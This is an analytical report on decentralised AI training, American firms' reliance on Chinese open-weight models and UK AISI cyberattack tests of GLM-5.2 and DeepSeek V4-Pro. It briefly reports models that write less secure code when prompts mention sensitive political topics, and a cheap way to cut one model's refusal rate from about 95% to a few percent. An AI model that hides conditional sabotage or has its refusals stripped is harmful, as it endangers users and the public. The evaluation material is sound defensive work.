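Learners can also shrink each update before they send it. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Covenant AI, the start-up that trained Covenant-72B, used both in a method called SparseLoCo. It divides each matrix of parameters into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Every change takes two bits for its size and twelve for its position in the block, so compression reduces the data by a factor of

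(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

The learners also exchanged updates only once every 30 inner steps. Together, these two savings mean that each learner uploads about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. Dividing Epoch AI's 5,000 years by 4,400 gives a little over one year. The true figure would be higher, because each learner in SparseLoCo has to download every other learner's update separately.

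Discarding 63 of every 64 changes would badly harm training without a correction called error feedback. Each learner keeps a record of the changes it left out, reduces it by 5% each round and adds it to the next update before choosing what to send. Repeated small changes to a parameter in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send.

Training over the internet seems to reduce model quality only modestly so far. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024, combined DiLoCo with eight-bit updates. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on the ECI, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used similar compute. This is a single rough comparison, and the heavier compression in SparseLoCo could reduce quality further.

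### Splitting one model across many machines

DiLoCo doesn't help someone with a gaming computer to train a large model, because each learner must hold the whole model and the extra data needed for training. Covenant AI expected every participant to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 datacentre chips. Pluralis instead splits the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages. Each machine holds one stage and passes its results to a machine with the next stage, and the corrections later travel back along the same path.

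These results are also too large for a home connection. In the Pluralis model, each stage sends 5,120 numbers per token to the next stage, and each sequence of text has 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, one sequence takes up 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbps. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that the numbers always lie in a much smaller space that every stage knows in advance. A machine can then send about 51 coordinates per token, and the next machine can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers exactly.

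The restriction makes the model less flexible. It has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same dimensions would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues found no harm to training in tests on smaller models. Their main run can't show whether the restriction harms a larger model, because the datacentre model they compared it with had the same restriction.

That run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens, using 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. Contributors supplied 330 machines, with about 60 taking part at a time, and more than half had a high-end gaming card, either the RTX 4090 or 5090. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet training recovered even after a large group left at once. For each unit of rated computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster. The model's training loss,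 a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed slightly above that of the version Pluralis trained in a datacentre for less than half as long.

Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the pooled computing power, and it kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. With machines in every stage, Pluralis could have assembled the whole model in this run, although Avraham and colleagues describe the system as one where no single party ever has the full weights.

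A more radical design would let each machine train its part of the model without waiting for the others. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give every block of layers its own version of the training task and join the blocks afterwards. On a small text dataset, their model reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a model trained normally. In simulations, the method worked as well as synchronised training when 86% of updates arrived in time, but quality fell sharply below about 60%. The tests were very small, so BlockTrain is still a research idea.

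### Decentralised reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the machines only write attempts. They download new weights from time to time and send back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient.

To avoid waiting for every download, the writers can use weights that are two to five updates old. Their attempts then come from a slightly outdated model, and the training machines have to process each one again with the current weights. The writers need enough memory for the whole model, but not for the extra data that training requires.

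Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems to train QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained. If all the attempts at a problem were equally good or bad, the model had nothing to learn from them, so Prime Intellect discarded them and needed more attempts as a result. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as the training machines. Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

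INTELLECT-2 is probably the most useful example of how volunteers could contribute to open AI, because they didn't have to do the long first stage of training. But they could start only because Alibaba had published the weights of a model it had already trained.

### What the runs produced

Covenant-72B is the largest of the well-documented runs. The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Nous Research's Consilience 40B are calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

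| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% on MMLU |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | reinforcement learning only | small next to QwQ-32B's own training | further trained an existing model |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% on MMLU |
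| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | loss close to a datacentre version |

Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU, so more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research described the run as proof that its network could train at scale and said it would now aim for quality, training several new models in parallel.

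Unlike INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, which accepted only approved participants, Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware, so some people might submit useless or harmful updates. Covenant AI coordinated the run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors. A program called a validator tested samples of the updates by measuring the model's loss before and after applying them. It also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. If it didn't, the participant received a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work. Finally, the system scaled each update relative to the typical size so that no single participant could dominate the average.

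An average of 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from about 17 of them. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was 82%, although its model was a seventh of the size.

The connection speeds in the Covenant paper don't quite fit those times. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about two gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at the stated limit of 110 megabits per second. The times nearly fit if the limits were meant to be in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times faster. In that case, participants downloaded at up to four gigabits per second, much faster than the home connections in Epoch AI's example.

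Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored slightly higher on MMLU (67.1% to 65.6%) and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% to 84.3%). It also performed about as well as K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained on a conventional cluster. After further training as chatbots, however, K2 solved 79% of a set of school mathematics problems and Covenant-72B solved 64%. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to data and training recipes. Covenant AI also had newer data than Meta did, so the comparison with Llama 2 may hide some of the performance lost by training over the internet.

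Others have claimed or planned larger models. 0G Labs (2026) said it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile, and so had beaten Covenant-72B to the record. The company based this claim on parameter count, but training compute also depends on the number of tokens. In March 2026 it began to retrain the model in public and promised to release the weights. A month later, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B on the same part of the Bittensor network. Covenant AI had left by then, and the remaining organisers wanted the run to coincide with an American regulator's review of an investment fund based on Bittensor's currency.

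### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI considered whether decentralised runs could close the thousandfold gap in compute between them and frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had been growing by about 20 times a year since 2020, and frontier runs by about five times. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued, it would close after

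ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years.

Epoch AI itself estimates five and a half years. The difference probably comes from rounding the starting gap to 1,000. Epoch's other figures imply that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as Consilience, which gives ln 1,700 ÷ ln 4, or about 5.4 years. Both calculations put the crossover between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

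Growth of 20 times a year is much easier for small experiments than for large ones, so Epoch AI also looked at how big a decentralised network could get. Its first comparison is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 100 days of training at that rate would come to

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

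That is enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, but only a twenty-fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. It would also take a much larger network than Covenant AI's. The batch sizes and round times in the Covenant paper imply that the participants together processed about 160,000 tokens a second, or 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Folding@home peaked at about 35 times that rate.

Bitcoin suggests a higher ceiling because it pays the people who run its machines. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment and facilities at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI datacentre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

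From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow by another factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. Those durations look too long. At the current rate of 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years (ln 50 ÷ ln 20) and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Replacing 20 with four, the factor by which the gap closes each year, gives roughly three and six years.

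On the corrected figures, decentralised training would reach even the Bitcoin ceiling by late 2028, at least two years before the projected crossover. After five more years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would take about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 500 times what a network with Bitcoin's resources could supply. Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised developers won't catch up this decade is therefore more likely to hold than its own timeline suggests.

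Continuing the trend already requires a large jump in compute. Twenty times Consilience's compute would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12 times what Covenant-72B used. The planned trillion-parameter model could reach that total by training on a trillion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token. Training it would also require many more participants than Covenant AI ever had at once.

### The case for a much larger network

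Supporters of decentralised training think these ceilings are too low. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, set out the argument for Pluralis two years before its public run and answered four objections: that home connections are too slow, that small devices can't hold large models, that pooled computing will always cost more, and that no network will ever be big enough. The answers to the first two have held up fairly well. Pluralis-8B was trained over ordinary internet links, mostly on consumer graphics cards, with a moderate loss of efficiency.

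On cost, Long argued that home computers don't need expensive cooling systems and can run wherever electricity is cheap. But Long considered the price of training secondary, because people would pay for the best model. A network that could combine more computing power than any company would therefore win, even if it used that power less efficiently.

Long cited Bitcoin's electricity use, which averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, as evidence that such a network was possible. The 350,000 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts, about one-seventieth as much. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) makes a similar case by comparing today's AI companies with mainframe makers before the personal computer.

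The Bitcoin comparison shows that a payment scheme can attract a huge amount of equipment to a network nobody owns. As Long acknowledged, though, mining doesn't use floating-point operations, so the machines can't simply switch to training. Miners also earn money as they go, while people who train a model have nothing to sell until it is good enough for someone to want. Long answered that a network could start with small, specialised models and grow from there.

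Pluralis-8B gives some idea of current demand to join such runs. Pluralis received requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted only 208, mainly because it had capped the number of contributors. Demand therefore exceeded what the system could handle, but it was in the hundreds. Fair Observer's article puts the run at thousands of GPUs, which doesn't match the 330 contributor machines in the paper.

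### Large companies can use the same methods

Methods that make training work over slow connections also help companies that own many datacentres. Google has developed DiLoCo further than anyone, and its latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, doesn't require learners to stay synchronised. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for others if it has time to spare, and gives more weight to updates from learners that have processed more data. If one site fails, the rest keep training.

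Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with simulated failures. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its available chip time on useful work. A conventional system that could continue on the remaining chips managed 58%, and one that had to stop and wait managed 27%. The five-billion-parameter models trained under these conditions were about equally good.

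Google has also tried the method on real connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of two to five gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a separate simulation of eight datacentres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

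The optimists are counting mainly on idle computing power, and Google can use this method to pool its own. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues let extra learners join and leave a run as if chips were available only at certain times of day. When the extra learners had three times as much computing power as the permanent ones, training took 62% of the original time with no clear loss of quality. The method can also combine different generations of chips.

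Epoch AI counted computing power equivalent to 15.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips worldwide at the end of 2025, with about 2% of it in the largest single datacentre. Ownership is far more concentrated than location, so volunteers have less of an opportunity than this spread suggests. According to research that Transformer cites, only about a dozen companies own enough datacentre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites.

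Companies with enough money don't need DiLoCo to train across distant sites. Epoch AI's design for a ten-gigawatt training run places datacentres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and links them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would exchange full gradients after every batch, as in ordinary data parallelism. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, this would require links of six petabits per second, 100 million times as fast as the home connection in the 5,000-year example. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, and each batch about five seconds.

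The whole network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacentres. In 100 days, the datacentres could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 17 times more than the Bitcoin comparison allows. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough electricity, because several sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated engineering.

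### What decentralised training adds to open AI

People who want a strong open model can currently get more computing power from one donor than from a network of volunteers. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model whose developers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they work. The foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing power. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens. This training would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B took.

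Donors can stop giving, however, just as companies can stop publishing their models. The main attraction of a decentralised network is that it could carry on if Moonshot, Alibaba and the others closed their models. Volunteers could take the last published weights, which would still be available, and improve them with reinforcement learning, as they did with QwQ-32B. Rules that rely on finding large datacentres would also be harder to apply to such a network.

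The existing networks still depend on individual companies. Pluralis decided which machines could join its run, and could remove one by declining to renew its credentials. Covenant AI's participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company. If Pluralis or Cloudflare had withdrawn partway through, the contributors would have had to replace its services before continuing.

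Paying contributors can also conflict with publishing what they make. Pluralis wants future models to stay inside the network, split up so that nobody can extract the full weights. Contributors would then own the model together and could charge for its use, which might pay for open AI. But a hospital couldn't download such a model, and a researcher couldn't inspect it. It would be closed by the definition used for every other model here, although no single company would control it.

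Epoch AI expects better chips and more efficient training to help make decentralised models a useful part of open AI, even if they never reach the frontier. For now they are a weak substitute for the models that companies release. In 2026, Covenant-72B only matched a model from 2023. A business that wants capable open weights today has to get them from a company, usually a Chinese one.

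## American companies that run on Chinese open models

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating why American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the findings on 20 November as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The committees questioned three companies in detail: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three find open models good enough for everyday commercial work. But Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer, so it is harder to see how the supply of free models can last.

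### What the companies use and why

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a second model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's own flagship model, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

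The three companies told the committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Airbnb said closed models gave it "limited flexibility" because it couldn't adapt them as freely as open ones. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

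American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. AI Central's *The Undercut* cites an even larger gap, with a million input tokens costing $0.14 on DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 on GPT-5.5, but this compares a cheap model with a flagship. An employee of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, put the usual saving at 60 to 90%. The saving can be smaller over a whole task because some models use more tokens to finish it. Kimi K3, for instance, cost only about 10% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

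### The alleged security risks

One of the chairmen's concerns is hidden behaviour. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, and they warn that ordinary evaluations may miss this. Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because any AI model can have flaws that tests don't catch. DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. Those precautions would protect Cursor's customers less, because they put AI-written code into their own software and may not notice a subtle weakness.

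Airbnb's use of Chinese models puts its customer data at less risk than people might expect. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees accepted that running a downloaded model in the United States greatly reduces the chance of data reaching China.

The chairmen also warn about cyberattacks. In September, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without human help. Someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is a serious danger, but it has little to do with Airbnb or DoorDash, because attackers can download Zhipu's model whether or not American businesses use it.

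The chairmen's remaining concern is dependence, which they compare with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment. A House committee warned about the two Chinese manufacturers in 2012, but rural phone companies kept buying because the equipment was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, where it is hard to trace.

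DoorDash's evidence makes the comparison with telecoms look weaker. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the comparison fails for the weights themselves, which a user can keep forever, but that users who want to keep up still depend on the supplier for the next release.

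Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Anysphere also has a commercial reason to do so, because SpaceX, which bought the company in August at a valuation of $60 billion, is developing its own Grok models.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that federal cybersecurity grants could no longer pay for Chinese models. The bans wouldn't cover ordinary commercial uses such as Airbnb's customer support. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from such a list.

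The chairmen also want the government to help build American open models, through public computing power, federal purchases and lawful access to closed American models for training. Uren considers this the best idea in the report and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it, because it could let competitors distil their models legally.

### What switching saves

Revolut, a British digital bank with about 2,000 engineers, has published unusually detailed figures. It used to pay for Anthropic's Claude Code under strict budgets, and some engineers spent between $1,000 and $10,000 a month. In April 2026 it began running Z.ai's GLM-5.1 itself. TechRadar's *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI* reports that running it on 56 NVIDIA B200 chips costs about $0.30 per million tokens, roughly a tenth of the commercial price. GLM handles only text, so Revolut still sends work involving images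 to closed models.

Revolut's headline saving of 90% is probably too high. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* cites an analysis that found the figure left out cloud, staff and monitoring costs, and Revolut hasn't said whether it owns or rents the chips.

Running a model privately also pays off only if the chips stay busy:

cost per token = hourly cost of the server ÷ (maximum tokens per hour × share of capacity used).

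A server running at a quarter of its capacity produces tokens at four times the cost of one at full capacity. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the Belgian research institute imec tested several set-ups on 64 real coding tasks. A small open model on one chip solved about a third of them, while the frontier model solved 40. The largest open model did as well as the frontier model but needed eight B200 chips. Revolut has seven times as many chips and 2,000 engineers to keep them busy. A small company would find it harder to match Revolut's savings.

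Many smaller companies therefore rent open models from a host. The automation company Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions, and Coinbase halved its AI spending while running 1,200 agents on Chinese models, according to AI Central.

The German software company SAP expects more than €2 billion in efficiency gains over two years from using cheaper models, but it is unclear whether all of these are open-weight. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* describes them as open-weight, while Reuters' *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives* mentions only their lower cost. SAP uses more than 70 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it may have switched partly to cheaper closed ones. It still expects its total AI spending to rise.

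Cybernews also reports a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Not all of those models will be Chinese, and companies don't always carry out their plans.

### Downloads, tokens and revenue

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the year before the House report. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because an automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers. Counts of derivative models, which others have adapted from an original, have a similar problem. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March, but a hobbyist's experiment adds as much to that total as Airbnb's support assistant.

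Token counts are a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter's records show that 60% of the tokens Americans requested in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, also give a figure close to 60%, but for Chinese models' share of tokens across the whole platform, which had almost tripled since January.

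OpenRouter's data can overstate or understate the use of Chinese models. Its customers want to compare models and switch between them, so they probably care more about price than most. OpenAI had only 7.5% of the platform's tokens in AI Central's figures, which makes sense if most OpenAI customers buy directly from the company. OpenRouter's data also excludes models that companies run themselves, so the chairmen warn that its spending data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Revolut's engineers, for instance, could double their use of GLM without changing OpenRouter's figures.

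Few companies publish revenue by model, but token shares and prices give a rough estimate. If open models handle a share s of the tokens, and closed models charge p times as much per token, then

open share of revenue = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × p).

At the August share of 60%, open models earn about 38% of the revenue if they are 60% cheaper than closed ones (p = 2.5), 13% if they are 90% cheaper (p = 10), and 5% at the extreme price ratio of 30. Open models can therefore account for most of the usage on OpenRouter while closed ones earn most of the money. Developers of open models receive even less than these percentages, because anyone can host a typical open model and keep the income.

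### Who pays for the free models

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. The analysis it cites also found that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research computing, so a developer's full costs are higher. Chinese laboratories also pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, according to a Forbes report cited by the House chairmen.

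Selling access can recover some of this money, but low prices make it slow. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, at one point the most-used model on OpenRouter, processed 4.21 trillion tokens a week. At DeepSeek V4 Flash's input price, that much traffic would bring in

4.21 million × $0.14 × 52 ≈ $31 million a year,

and it would take more than six years to reach $200 million. At $1 per million tokens, it would take 11 months. Neither figure subtracts the cost of running the model, though a developer can also sell access outside OpenRouter.

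Some companies can afford to give a model away because they sell something else. Alibaba hopes developers who build on Qwen will rent its cloud computers. Its cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to September 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of the growth in its AI business to developers using Qwen. Sharma puts Alibaba's spending on new infrastructure at about $17 billion a year, so a $200 million training run would add just over 1% to that. This strategy works only if developers choose Alibaba's cloud, and Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen with an American provider and pays Alibaba nothing.

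NVIDIA benefits wherever the models run on its chips. Chinese chipmakers have a similar interest. DeepSeek designed the number format of one of its models for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it came out.

Moonshot has no large cloud or chip business to support it. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, gave the example of a start-up that builds a legal assistant on Kimi K2, a product Moonshot might never have made. The open model attracts such developers, and some may later pay for Moonshot's own service. Its income from the service had reportedly tripled by September, after K3's release. K3's licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, so Moonshot can demand a share when they profit from hosting the model.

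Free models also put pressure on the prices OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and lower revenue would leave them less to spend on research. Kotasthane and colleagues treat this as a separate motive for releasing such models. It seems a weak motive for a start-up, which would pay the whole cost of training while OpenAI's other competitors shared the benefit. It makes more sense as national policy.

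The Chinese government supports open models. It has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training. The House chairmen say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing to stay in business.

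Another explanation is that China lacks the chips to serve the whole world, so its companies let foreigners run the models themselves. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power. Kotasthane and colleagues reply that Alibaba, which has more AI chips than any other Chinese cloud company, is also the most active publisher of open models. This is good evidence that a chip shortage is not the companies' main motive, but Beijing could still value open weights because they help offset the shortage.

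### Companies that publish some models and keep others

In May 2026, all 17 Chinese models surveyed in RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) were open, while 64% of the 42 American ones were closed. But in mid-November Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Its earlier Qwen models remain available.

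OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b but keeps its main GPT models closed. Google likewise publishes its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. People can still download Meta's older Llama models, but Meta has not released its newer Muse models for download. A company with a strong closed model loses few sales by publishing a weaker one, and it may attract developers who later pay for the better model.

In March 2024, before Moonshot published any Kimi weights, Yang said that releasing a leading model would probably be irrational, and that companies further behind were more likely to release theirs because the models had little value otherwise. Moonshot's later behaviour fits this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open model but is still behind closed models. By Yang's reasoning, Chinese companies become more likely to stop publishing their best work as they become more successful.

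### Repetitive work for open models, new problems for closed ones

Lambert predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated tasks. Lambert expects closed models to dominate where one person keeps bringing new problems, as office workers do with an AI assistant. Closed-model developers run the products people use, so they can see where their models fail and train them on that feedback.

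Airbnb's call summaries fit the first half of the forecast. Rogin and Frankel also find that developers choose Chinese open models for large batches of similar tasks and for specialised work. Coding is harder to reconcile with the forecast, because programmers face new problems all the time. Yet Revolut made GLM the default for its engineers, and programming accounts for more than half of OpenRouter's traffic.

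Cursor's example suggests that the company running a product gets the feedback from its users, even if another company trained the underlying model. Anysphere can use what it learns from Cursor's users to improve a model built on Kimi. Closed developers still have far more users, but a successful product built on open weights can get some of the same benefit.

Lambert also expected Chinese developers to run into funding trouble before their American rivals did, possibly by the end of 2026, and thought any slowdown in their models would follow three to nine months later. The evidence so far is mixed. Zhipu has raised billions of dollars by selling shares and Moonshot's revenue has grown, but the heavy losses the chairmen describe and K3's stricter licence suggest that releasing models for free is expensive to sustain.

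Lambert thinks open models will survive anyway because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for users worldwide. If some companies stop publishing their models, another company or a government can pay to train one. Many governments could afford a single model at around $200 million, but to keep up, a sponsor would have to pay for a new one every few months.

### What would end the supply

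Kotasthane and colleagues describe three conditions under which China would have more reason to restrict its best models. First, the industry would have to shrink to five to eight large companies, which Beijing could coordinate. Second, foreign customers would have to depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they would pay rather than leave. Third, other countries would have to offer enough good open models that further Chinese releases did little to hurt American companies. They think only the first is well under way and expect gradual restrictions from late 2028, although Beijing is already considering limits.

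Companies could also close their best models sooner for their own reasons, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. In either case, Airbnb could keep using the Qwen models it already has but would lose the next release. The damage would depend on how quickly someone else offered a replacement. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a wait of 12 to 18 months would give China real leverage, while a few months would mostly drive customers to China's competitors.

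The wait now looks closer to a few months. In the latest ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, released at the start of December, is much stronger than that model. By Raschka's measurements, Ergo is 177 days behind the closed frontier and K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind it. A company that had to switch from K3.1 Pro to Ergo would fall back by 84 days of frontier progress and would then depend on Amazon to keep publishing its models.

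## The UK government's cyberattack tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

A company that builds products on open models wants them to stay close to the frontier. People who defend computer networks would rather have a long lag, because nobody can withdraw a model that is good at hacking once its weights are public. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tracked their cyberattack skills since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of the lag in this field, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

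The institute tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and put them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

### The 70 tasks and the simulated network

Each of 70 short tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. UK AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years in security, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

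The other test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks. It represents a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
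| Lag on the tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the range | level with Opus 4.5 | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on the range | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |
| Cost of a full run on the range (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | about $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

The headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not the best closed model at cyberattacks even then, so V4-Pro's lag on the cyber range must be longer than seven months.

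GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. The institute also has far fewer ranges than tasks, so it treats the longer lag on the range as weaker evidence.

Other testers got similar results for short tasks. CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's general ability as similar to that of the older GPT-5.2, so GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that open models trail by 5.7 months.

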